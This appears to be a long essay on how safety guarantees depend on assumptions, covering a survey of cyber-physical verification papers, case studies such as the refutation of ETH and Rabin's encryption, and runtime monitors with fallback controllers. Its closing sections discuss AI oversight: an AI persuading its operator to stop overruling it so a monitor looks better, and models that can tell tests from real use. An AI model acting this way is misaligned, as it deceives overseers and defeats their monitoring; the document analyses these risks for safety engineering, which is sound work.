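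Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about computers that control physical machines. Of these, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. The papers contained 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions.

Li and colleagues marked up the papers in three rounds. First they recorded each guarantee, its assumptions, and any stated consequences of an assumption failing. They looked for words and phrases like "assume", "provided that" and "subject to", and included implied assumptions. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula and noted what the formula needed, such as probabilities or statements about time. In the second round they gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, and in the third they sorted the tags into four categories. They coded a sample of 10% to 20% twice to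 check consistency.

The shares below are out of 637 tags rather than 423 assumptions, because one assumption can have several tags. The examples are for a self-driving car.

| Category | Share of tags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations of motion are accurate up to a stated speed |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other drivers never brake harder than a stated limit |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² |
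| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The camera detects every obstacle within 50 m |

About half of the tags concern how the engineers simplified the system (35.5%) or whether the resulting model is accurate enough (14.3%). So researchers in this field often do state that their proofs depend on a model, which is the condition critics supposedly overlook.

Researchers are less explicit about how a machine perceives its surroundings. Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of the guarantee tags, and a machine that misses an obstacle can easily cause an accident. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues suggest that in many papers, researchers take accurate sensors for granted. Assumptions about sensors can be exact, as in a proof they cite by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay. It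 assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, so an engineer can count the missing measurements and see when the condition fails.

Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, although these systems now often include such networks. The stated assumptions usually concerned training, or a limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Most papers treated the network as just another mathematical function. If such a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network caused the failure.

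Li and colleagues also found that papers often replace random events with fixed bounds, which hides how much risk remains. They recommend this form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

D stands for the collection of data before the system operates, and Ω for chance events while it operates. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting systems would keep their guarantee on at least 99% of runs. A paper that reports only the 99% omits the chance, of up to 5%, that the data collected will produce a system that falls short of that figure.

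### What the survey can't show

Li and colleagues write that researchers rarely specify assumptions in a precise, testable form. This claim appears in their introduction and is based partly on earlier work, and they don't report how many of the 423 meet that standard. They also excluded conditions too vague to be false, so the survey doesn't show how often papers rely on such conditions.

The selection of papers probably makes the field look better than it is, because the survey included only papers with explicit guarantees, and people who state a guarantee carefully may well state its conditions carefully too. Other choices could make the field look worse. The broad tag for simplifications may have included some assumptions about sensors and networks, and a paper may omit an assumption because of a page limit. Li and colleagues warn that the gaps may not exist in deployed systems.

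The survey also left out research on human interaction and on security, which partly explains why assumptions about human behaviour received less than 6% of the tags, and security only 1% of the guarantee tags. Critics of guarantees for AI expect assumptions about people and attackers to fail. The survey supports the charge for models, supports it less for sensors and neural networks, and provides little evidence on the assumptions most in dispute.

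A count also cannot show whether stating an assumption helps once it fails, so one has to look at cases. Four well-documented cases range from a condition stated in the titles of papers to one that the original paper never mentioned.

### A condition in the title

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition joins up to three of the variables with "or". There are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, is roughly that no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings when conditions can join more than three variables.

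Nobody could prove either hypothesis, so computer scientists used them as assumptions. They proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm solves this problem faster than a given bound". These theorems are conditional in the same way as safety guarantees.

Some researchers state their assumption in the title. A 2015 paper on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another, was titled "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)". The Boston Globe reported it under the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist". Moshe Vardi then criticised the title and the use of SETH in an editorial in *Communications of the ACM*. Piotr Indyk, one of the paper's two authors, replied in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that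 the paper stated the assumption in its title, abstract, introduction and main text. He agreed that the newspaper had left it to the end, where readers could easily miss it. His best guess was that SETH was true, and most people he had asked thought the same.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is also false, because it implies ETH. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers had assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

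The theorem about edit distance is that the problem is hard if SETH is true. If SETH is false, the theorem is still correct, but it gives no reason to think that the problem is either hard or easy.

Computer scientists therefore had to recheck the affected problems. One of them, vertex cover, asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that now have faster algorithms, because it can be translated compactly into 3-SAT. But if the chosen points must also be connected to each other, a natural translation for a network of n points needs about n log n variables, and the speedup disappears. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(m/√log m)) for a closely related counting problem with m conditions. Replacing m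 with n log n gives an exponent of about n√log n, and that bound is worse than the time needed to try all 2ⁿ sets of points.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it, SH says that no deterministic algorithm decides formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. To refute SH, an algorithm would have to divide the exponent by a fixed power of L, and the new algorithms divide it by much less. When L is 2¹⁰⁰, dividing by √log L means dividing by 10, while dividing by L^0.1 means dividing by 1,024. SH is still only an assumption, and because it assumes less than ETH, it generally supports weaker results.

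A third response was to look for unconditional lower bounds, which don't depend on assumptions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the refutations as a reason to do this, but acknowledges that such bounds for computers in general are far beyond current techniques. Its own results cover a restricted kind of circuit.

The refutation of ETH has had almost no practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points* calculates that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store. Anyone who needed 3-SAT to be slow at realistic sizes was relying on a different assumption from ETH, and these algorithms do not contradict that assumption.

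Because authors had named ETH, other people could find the affected papers by searching for it, and some repairs appeared within weeks. Naming it also gave sceptics a specific claim to doubt. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH publicly for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). But hundreds of papers still depended on the same unproven assumption, so they all lost that support on the same day. Naming the assumption also didn't reveal every consequence of its failure. The refutation also disproves another conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which neither company's paper mentions.

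### A condition that real machines never meet

An adaptive controller, such as an autopilot that learns how an aircraft responds, adjusts its own settings while it runs. In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several such controllers would always keep a machine stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's *relative degree*, roughly the number of lags between a command and its effect.

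Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues pointed out in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) that this assumption is never true of a real machine. Every machine has small delays and fast vibrations that its designers leave out of the model, and nobody can count them all. The theory also left out disturbances such as the hum from mains electricity.

They tested what happens in simulations, which they describe more fully in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). One simulated machine was

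y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u,

where u is the command, y is the response, and s is the symbol engineers use for taking a derivative. The first fraction is the part the designer knows about, which takes about a second to respond. The second is the part missing from the model. It responds about fifteen times faster and barely affects slow movements, so leaving it out looks harmless.

The controller was meant to hold the output at 2. When Rohrs and colleagues added an oscillation of size 0.5 to the output, the system seemed to settle into a steady ripple. Meanwhile, one of the controller's settings slowly drifted up or down, and eventually the system became unstable.

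The algebra explains the drift. The controller changes a setting k at a rate equal to the product of a measured signal w and the error e. An oscillation at frequency ω gets into both:

w = b + c sin ωt, e = a sin(ωt + φ).

Two oscillations of the same frequency have a product that usually doesn't average to zero, so

k(t) = k₀ + ½act cos φ + terms that stay bounded.

The middle term grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. Once k is large enough, the missing fast dynamics make the system unstable. Halving the disturbance only makes this take four times as long, so a short test would show nothing wrong.

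In this case the theorists had stated the critical assumption, and an engineer could easily check whether a real machine met it. The assumption would do well on the first test suggested earlier, that useful assumptions should be easier to check than safety itself. Real machines never met it, but a check is only useful if somebody makes it and acts on the result.

Charles Rohrs was a doctoral student when he began presenting these results at conferences in 1980. Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, wrote a commentary published with the 1985 paper. He thanked Rohrs for "sticking your neck out" and said the dispute had inspired a lot of work on robustness.

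Nobody had found a mistake in the original theorems. The 1982 paper concluded that none of the algorithms it considered could be trusted in practical designs. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published and raises the question of how the adaptive systems already in use differ from them. Åström partly answered this by explaining that a controller learns wrong settings when its input varies too little to reveal how the machine behaves. Engineers can therefore monitor the input and add small test signals or stop the adaptation when necessary. He wrote that several practical systems already did something similar. Rohrs and colleagues wanted a known stable controller as a backup, and warned that test signals were not a complete solution because they have to be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbance.

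Repairing the theory took much longer. According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, the foundations date from the early 1980s, but useful figures for how much model error an adaptive system can tolerate remained an open problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues offer a solution for linear machines whose internal state engineers can measure. The resulting guarantee has better conditions, but engineers still have to check whether their own machine meets them.

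### A condition that the same program broke

Distributed systems, which keep copies of data on several computers so that the service continues if one crashes, are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

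Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used a protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice. Chapar was supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which one user posts a request and another replies. The network then delivers an old message again, which overwrites the request, so a third user sees the reply but not the request.

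Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in the formal model hold. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI give the same defence, and it was correct in this case. But the developers' own program had broken the condition, and a user would still have received wrong data. The developers also suggested several repairs, such as having servers acknowledge each message.

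Other assumptions were less visible. One crash in Verdi came from code generated from the verified part. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of one type of memory while listing the missing requests. The proof assumed unlimited memory. In another Verdi bug, the program deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps would lose data.

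Most users would expect IronFleet to carry out each request exactly once, even if the request arrives twice, but its specification left out this requirement. The program did meet the requirement, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior. The developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the standard definition of correctness differently. They added a clarifying comment to the code.

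Three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst made IronFleet's build tool report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. A faulty set of files in the same package made the prover crash every time it started on that installation. None of the three was in the part of a tool that reasons about proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the verified code implemented the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

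The bugs were concentrated in components of a few hundred lines each, at the boundary between what the developers had proved and what they had assumed. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore write tests for the assumptions alone. Their toolkit duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts writing to disk, and checks that the verifier rejects programs it should reject. It catches 13 of the 16 bugs. These tests took little effort because the boundary was clear, but the developers hadn't run them, and outsiders found most of the bugs.

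### A condition that the paper left out

In 1979 Michael Rabin published the first encryption scheme with a proof that breaking it is as hard as solving a well-known mathematical problem. MIRI used the case in 2013 to show why "provable security" is a misleading phrase.

The owner of the scheme chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n. In the scheme's simplest form, the sender encrypts a number x by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. Knowing p and q makes it easy for the owner to undo this by finding square roots.

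Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proved that anyone else who can find these square roots can also find p and q. For example, let n = 77 = 7 × 11. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have a square with that remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Suppose someone has a program that finds such square roots. They pick 10 in secret, give the program 23, and get back one of the four. If it is 32, the difference from 10 is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is the factor 11. If it is 45, the difference is 35, which gives the factor 7 in the same way. The other two answers, 10 and 67, don't give a factor. The program receives only 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four they picked, and each try has a one in two chance of success.

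Rabin stated in his paper's abstract that the scheme is secure as long as nobody can factor large numbers in practice. He also proved that a program that finds the roots in only one case in a thousand could be used to factor n, so if factoring is infeasible, an attacker can't feasibly find the roots for even that small a share of messages.

Soon afterwards Ron Rivest noticed that an attacker can get the roots from the owner, who already has a program to find them. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, explain that if an attacker squares a number and tricks the owner into decrypting the result, the attacker can follow the steps in Rabin's proof exactly. After k such requests, the probability of having found p and q is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, or 99.9% for ten requests. With p and q, the attacker can read every message to that owner. Basic RSA, an older scheme without such a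 proof, is also open to this kind of attack, but each request reveals only one message.

Factoring was as hard as before, so the assumption Rabin had stated still held. The attack violated a different assumption, that the owner never decrypts a message on an attacker's behalf. Rabin had considered a similar attack on digital signatures, in which an adversary submits chosen documents for the owner to sign with the same secret, hoping to learn p and q. He didn't think this was a serious threat, because the owner signs a scrambled digest of each document, not the document itself. He noted that the owner also has to try random endings for the document until the digest can be signed, which gives further protection. He didn't discuss the same attack on decryption.

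Finding the missing assumption here took an expert who asked what else an attacker might do. The stated assumption may even have distracted people from it. Koblitz and Menezes admit that their first books on cryptography discussed security only in terms of the underlying mathematical problem. Yet they write that almost all the effective attacks on the most popular systems exploited a weakness in how people used the mathematics.

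The theorem was still true, and security could still be based on factoring. If the sender adds random digits to a message before squaring it, the owner can return the message without the digits, and the attacker no longer receives the complete square root. In the 1980s cryptographers also began to include the attacker's powers in the definition of security. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proved that, under their signature scheme, an attacker can't forge a signature on a new document even after getting signatures on any other documents, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures.

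The broader definitions covered attacks that people had not foreseen in detail. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a version of RSA that standards bodies had approved. The attacker sends many altered messages and records which ones the receiving computer rejects as badly formed. Each error message reveals a little about the decrypted text, so the attacker in effect gets a partial answer to a decryption request. According to Koblitz and Menezes, a version proven secure against attackers who can request full decryptions would have withstood this attack.

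Koblitz and Menezes point out that the usual definitions of security in cryptography ignore the physical computer, and attackers have recovered secrets by measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt a message or how much electricity it uses.

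## Whether a failing assumption can be noticed in time

The second part of the field's answer to its critics is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch to something safer when one fails. Monitoring helps only if it detects the failure while there is still something safe to switch to.

### A way back at every step

Engineers have designed systems like this since the 1990s under the name Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A switching rule hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller before the system leaves the *recoverable states*, which are those from which the fallback can still keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which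 the aircraft rolls, then pulls up.

The car that Selvaraj and colleagues verified works in much the same way. Its recoverable states are those in which the obstacle is further away than the stopping distance.

The switching rule has to act before a violation occurs. Ordinary software can often stop at an error and try something else, but a physical system cannot go back in time, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, a monitor that checks only for that one-foot gap will raise the alarm when a crash is already inevitable, so it has to check the stopping distance instead.

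Working out which states are recoverable is often the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this limits how good a switching rule can be. If engineers make the region of recoverable states too small, the fallback keeps interrupting useful work, and if they make it too large, the fallback takes over too late.

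Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid calculating the region in advance. Their program looks for one safe plan at each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller, which may be unverified too, extends the command into a plan that ends somewhere safe. A car might park at the roadside, and a group of aircraft might fly in separate circles.
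3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries on with the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one, the system always has a safe plan available, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A module that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem's conditions, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller stays in charge throughout if the controllers are good enough and the module accepts every safe plan.

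Black-box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. With three aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system based on neural networks let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the existing system failed again, and black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

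The thin margin in the second case is deliberate, because the module intervenes only as much as it must, but it makes safety depend heavily on the simulation. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system, which they don't consider too burdensome because traditional control theory also needs one. They can allow for sensor noise and disturbances within stated bounds, and for seven robots this check took about two milliseconds. But a plan to brake at 6 m/s² would pass the simulation and still fail on ice. Protecting the system from a wrong model takes a different kind of monitor, because Simplex only protects it from its advanced controller.

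### How early the warning has to come

Suppose an assumption fails. Let D be the longest time the monitor can take to detect this, S the time the switch takes to have an effect, and τ the shortest time in which the system could leave its recoverable states. The requirement is

D + S < τ.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) describes a car that needs 20 milliseconds to compute and check a new control law, but has only 19 milliseconds of proven safety left under its current one. A monitor that reports only whether the car is safe now will not detect that too little time remains.

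Malik therefore converts distance into time. In his test case, one car follows another, and h is the number of metres left before the gap reaches a safety boundary. The cars may approach each other at no more than 4 m/s at the boundary, and somewhat faster further away. The time that remains is then at least

τ(h) = (√(16 + 16h) − 4) / 8 seconds.

At h = 3 m, τ(h) is half a second. The program orders a new control law when τ(h) falls to L + 2Δt, where L is the longest delay before the new law takes over and Δt is the interval between checks. If Δt is 5 milliseconds, the program has to act about 0.25 m before the boundary when L is 50 milliseconds, and about 0.49 m before it when L is 100 milliseconds.

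In simulation, the car ended up about 8 m and 12 m past the boundary under two monitors that reacted to distance and ignored the delay, however long the delay was. Under Malik's method, it stayed 0.44 m inside. It did the same under a method that simulates the car's future at every check, but each check took 121 microseconds on a small processor, compared with 2 for Malik's formula. In most settings, neither of these two methods had to switch to a new control law, so the test is better evidence that ignoring delay is dangerous than that the formula always leaves enough time. The proof also assumes that the final switch to the fallback is instantaneous and that the fallback is safe wherever it may have to take over.

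### Monitors derived from the proof

Someone still has to decide what the monitor should check. ModelPlex, a method for the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the checks from the verified model and proves that passing them is enough for the model's safety proof to apply to the running system.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a toy car that is p metres from a wall and can set its velocity v instantly. The controller chooses a new velocity at least every T seconds. The car has to keep p above zero, and ModelPlex turns this into the condition

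p + Tv > 0.

A car 10 m from the wall with T = 0.5 s may therefore approach at any speed below 20 m/s. The monitor needs only the chosen velocity, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simple program.

ModelPlex also produces checks on the model itself. If the model assumes that a car's brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s must slow the car to 19.4 m/s or less. A reading of 19.8 m/s would mean that the model is wrong about the car or the road. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this with ordinary Simplex monitors, which check only whether the control decisions are safe.

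Checking commands and checking the model give very different protection. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command, because software can replace the command before it reaches the brakes or the motor. A wrong model can be detected only after its physical effects have begun. For this case, they prove recovery if the fallback steps in where the violation starts and the physics then follows the model again. On ice, the second condition fails because the brakes still deliver only 2 m/s² after the switch.

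Prebet and colleagues tested two safeguards that check the commands of a neural network driving a simulated car on a motorway. Without them, the car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made an emergency stop, because such stops were rare in the network's training. There were no crashes with either safeguard. One replaced unsafe commands with a fallback, and the other chose the safe command the network ranked highest.

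The check on the model worked less well because the simulator and the verified model disagreed so often that the full check would have disabled the second safeguard in most situations. For example, the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. Prebet and colleagues therefore kept only a check that the cars were in a state the proof covers. Their results are good evidence for monitoring commands, but provide little evidence about whether a monitor can detect in time that the model's physics is wrong.

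In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied similar checks to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real roads. He simulated drives through Tokyo's Shinjuku district and split them into more than 2,600 short stretches. The proof shows that the car can reach its next target point, within a stated tolerance, if certain conditions hold. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 84% of the stretches met every condition, and the car reached the target in all of them. In about 9%, the car did not meet the proof's conditions at the start. In the remaining 7%, it broke a condition on the way and then usually missed the target.

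In a more detailed simulator, the share of stretches that met every condition fell to 77%, but again none of those stretches missed the target. The alarms were therefore informative, but Ishii ran the checks on recorded logs after the drives, so he didn't test whether the alarms would have come early enough to help.

### Finding out about the ice

Suppose the car from the first example is travelling at 20 m/s on a road that has frozen. A monitor that compares the car's braking with the model has no data until the car brakes. If the car first brakes because an obstacle has appeared 50 m ahead, even an immediate alarm comes too late, because the car needs 110 m to stop on ice. The car left its recoverable states when it drove onto the ice at that speed, so τ was already zero.

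The car therefore needs an earlier sign of ice and a lower speed to fall back to. The highest speed v from which it can stop within 50 m on ice satisfies

0.5v + v²/(2 × 2) = 50,

which gives about 13 m/s (47 km/h). Slowing down takes room as well. On dry road, getting from 20 to 13 m/s takes about 19 m of braking and 10 m of reaction, so a warning 29 m before the ice is enough. Once the car is on the ice, the braking alone takes 57 m, and an obstacle that appears in the meantime may be too close.

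A thermometer can give a warning before the car reaches ice. But it measures temperature, not grip, so the monitor depends on a further assumption, such as that roads are never slippery above 4°C. Oil or wet leaves could make that assumption false. The car would also drive very slowly on dry roads for much of the winter, because cold weather would trigger the warning even without ice.

A light test of the brakes measures grip directly, but a test at 1 m/s² succeeds on both dry road and ice. A test at 3 m/s² reveals ice, but not a wet road that allows 4 m/s², where a car going at 20 m/s needs 60 m to stop. To confirm that the car can stop within 50 m from that speed, the test has to reach 5 m/s², which is no longer light. A sensible compromise is to set the car's speed according to how hard it has tested the brakes. If it has just braked successfully at 3 m/s², it can travel at about 16 m/s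 and still stop within 50 m, as long as the road ahead is no worse than the road it tested.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a similar change from a dry road to a slippery one. It calls for experiments with gradual changes in grip, tyres new to the system, and faults that look like a slippery road. It also warns that the monitor, the fallback and the main controller may share a sensor or a power supply, so a single fault could disable all three.

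### Monitors calibrated on past cases

Where engineers have no good equations, they can set an alarm threshold from data. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this with a stated error rate. Suppose engineers have N records of runs that ended badly, and give each a score for how safe it looked shortly beforehand. If a new dangerous run comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it is no higher than the k-th lowest old score is therefore at least

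k/(N + 1).

With 50 recorded failures and the threshold at the 46th lowest score, the monitor catches at least 46/51 of new failures, or about 90%. Unless the alarm sounds all the time, the best catch rate that 50 failures can guarantee is 50/51, which is a miss rate of about 2%. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 recorded failures, which they could collect in a simulator but hopefully would never see in the real world.

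Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built such a monitor for test pilots, using 50 simulated failures. It must warn them 0.25 seconds before the aircraft's sideways acceleration exceeds 0.5 g. In simulated flights, the share of failures it missed stayed within the chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is like one more random draw from the range of aircraft in the simulator. It doesn't cover whether a pilot can do anything useful in 0.25 seconds, half the reaction time allowed for the car.

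The error rate may also leave out the error that matters most. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a robot failure detector calibrated on successful runs. Its guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs but not missed failures.

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the old ones, which is the "no distribution shift" assumption that Li and colleagues use as their example. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that relaxes this assumption. The method uses wider safety margins to allow the new data to differ from the old by up to a stated amount, but someone still has to know that the difference is no larger than that.

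*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that directly checks whether a verified model still fits the system. ("Alignment" here refers to this fit, not to an AI's goals.) The model gives a probability for each possible next state, and the monitor scores those probabilities once it observes the actual next state. If the model gives a door a 90% chance of opening and the door opens, the penalty is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the door stays shut, the penalty is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The monitor keeps a running average of the penalties, with a margin of error that is valid at every moment with a chosen probability.

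They tried this on eight standard models whose probabilities they had deliberately corrupted, and compared each corrupted model with the true one. They detected severe corruption after 29 to 52 observations on average. Milder corruption took 71 to 105 observations in five cases, and in the other three the monitor's result was still inconclusive after 1,000. At one observation every half second, 40 observations take 20 seconds, during which the car travels 400 m.

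The method of Henzinger and colleagues only measures how well the model has predicted so far, so it assumes much less than conformal prediction but doesn't show that the next prediction will be accurate. Engineers can give more weight to the observations that matter for the proof. For example, if the system can never leave a certain group of safe states according to the model, a single departure is a serious warning, while a wrong probability elsewhere may be harmless. But the monitor needs to observe the system's full state, which is possible for a small model but not for a person's state of mind.

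### What a monitor can observe

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor's designer has to determine which variables and events the monitor can observe, how much history to keep, and what would count as reliable evidence of a violation. An assumption can be testable in principle even if nothing measurable would reveal its failure in time to act. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) cites theoretical work on a related question, which properties can be determined from a finite record, where the verdict can be true, false or unknown.

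Assumptions differ in when their failure becomes visible:

| When a violation shows | Engineering example | Example from AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | The heater draws at most 300 W | The agent calls only permitted tools |
| Through a proxy | The road has enough grip, judged by temperature | The operator isn't being manipulated, judged by how often they overrule the AI |
| Only after harm | The approved list of DNA sequences contains nothing dangerous | The safety specification captures what people want |
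| Not at all | The machine has exactly as many lags as its model | In situations that have not yet come up, the AI will behave as it did in tests |

Monitors work best on assumptions in the first row, which include contracts for tool calls. But a list of permitted tools covers only a small part of what people want from an AI.

Proxies are less reliable for AI than for roads, where a temperature above 4°C suggests there is no ice, because an AI can influence the measurement used to monitor it. If an AI persuades its operator to stop overruling it, for example, the number of overrides falls, which looks like an improvement on the monitor's display.

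People usually discover that a specification fails to capture what they want only after a system has met it and someone is unhappy with the result. They can find some gaps earlier by reviewing plans or trying the system on a small scale. A small harm can then warn people of a larger one with the same cause. This doesn't work if the first failure is catastrophic, or if nobody connects the harm with the system, as with the chatbot that can't tell that a remark has hurt someone.

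Developers can partly check whether a model behaves in deployment as it did in tests by comparing its behaviour on ordinary tasks. But the assumption that it does also covers rare situations, such as a real opportunity to disable oversight, for which there may be no earlier example to compare. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about these situations if the model can tell a test from real use, and system cards (developers' reports on their tests of new models) published in 2026 record signs that some models can. A conformal monitor calibrated on tests would not help, because a run in which the model believes nobody is checking doesn't come from the same source as the test runs.

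A model can also fail here without recognising anything. After Prebet and colleagues retrained their driving network, it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but a verification tool still found thousands of starting situations that led to crashes in simulation. This was possible because the researchers had a precise definition of a crash and the network had only two small layers. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose AI.

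Engineers can at least record which assumptions they monitor. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labels for this in a machine-readable safety argument. Reviewers could then find the assumptions that nobody monitors.

### A fallback for an agent already at work

Even a prompt alarm is useless unless the system has a safe fallback. The car can slow to 13 m/s, and the aircraft can fly in circles. A general agent that answers email, writes software and orders supplies for thousands of customers has no obvious safe fallback.

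Switching off an agent doesn't stop the programs it has started, the orders it has placed, or the other agents working on its requests. If it was moving a hospital's records to a new computer, stopping halfway could leave doctors without either copy. If enough businesses depend on the agent, switching it off also causes damage, so the people in charge will hesitate. Replacing it with an older model keeps the work going, but the older model may have the same fault.

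*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists the hazards of each instruction, and fixed rules then determine the system's response. The system rejects an instruction with a severe hazard that it can't prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If important information is missing, or if its library of precautions has no entry for a hazard, it consults a person. Otherwise it authorises the task under set conditions, and the robot stops immediately if any of them fails.

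Asking a person before acting is a good fallback because nothing has happened yet. But the rules authorise anything they don't flag, and they can't flag a hazard that the language model fails to list. Stopping immediately is also not always safe. A robot can usually stop safely while carrying a cup, but not while helping someone out of bed.

Black-box Simplex suggests a stricter rule for general agents, allowing an action only if a safe way to stop will still exist afterwards. An agent would have to copy a database before changing it, and a bank could hold the agent's payments for a day. Programs the agent starts could have permissions that expire unless a person renews them. Expiring permissions are especially useful because they run out even if no monitor or person notices a problem.

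This rule would slow the agent down, and for many actions no such plan exists. Nobody can recall advice a customer has already followed or software strangers have already copied. To check a plan, the decision module would also have to predict how people and other programs will react, which requires the world model that critics doubted.

The timing requirement also applies when the fallback is a person. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to respond to an alarm and the agent makes one tool call per second, it makes 600 more calls before anyone intervenes. The agent has to wait for the reviewer unless all 600 calls are reversible.

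## Whether a guarantee can avoid assumptions about the AI's goals

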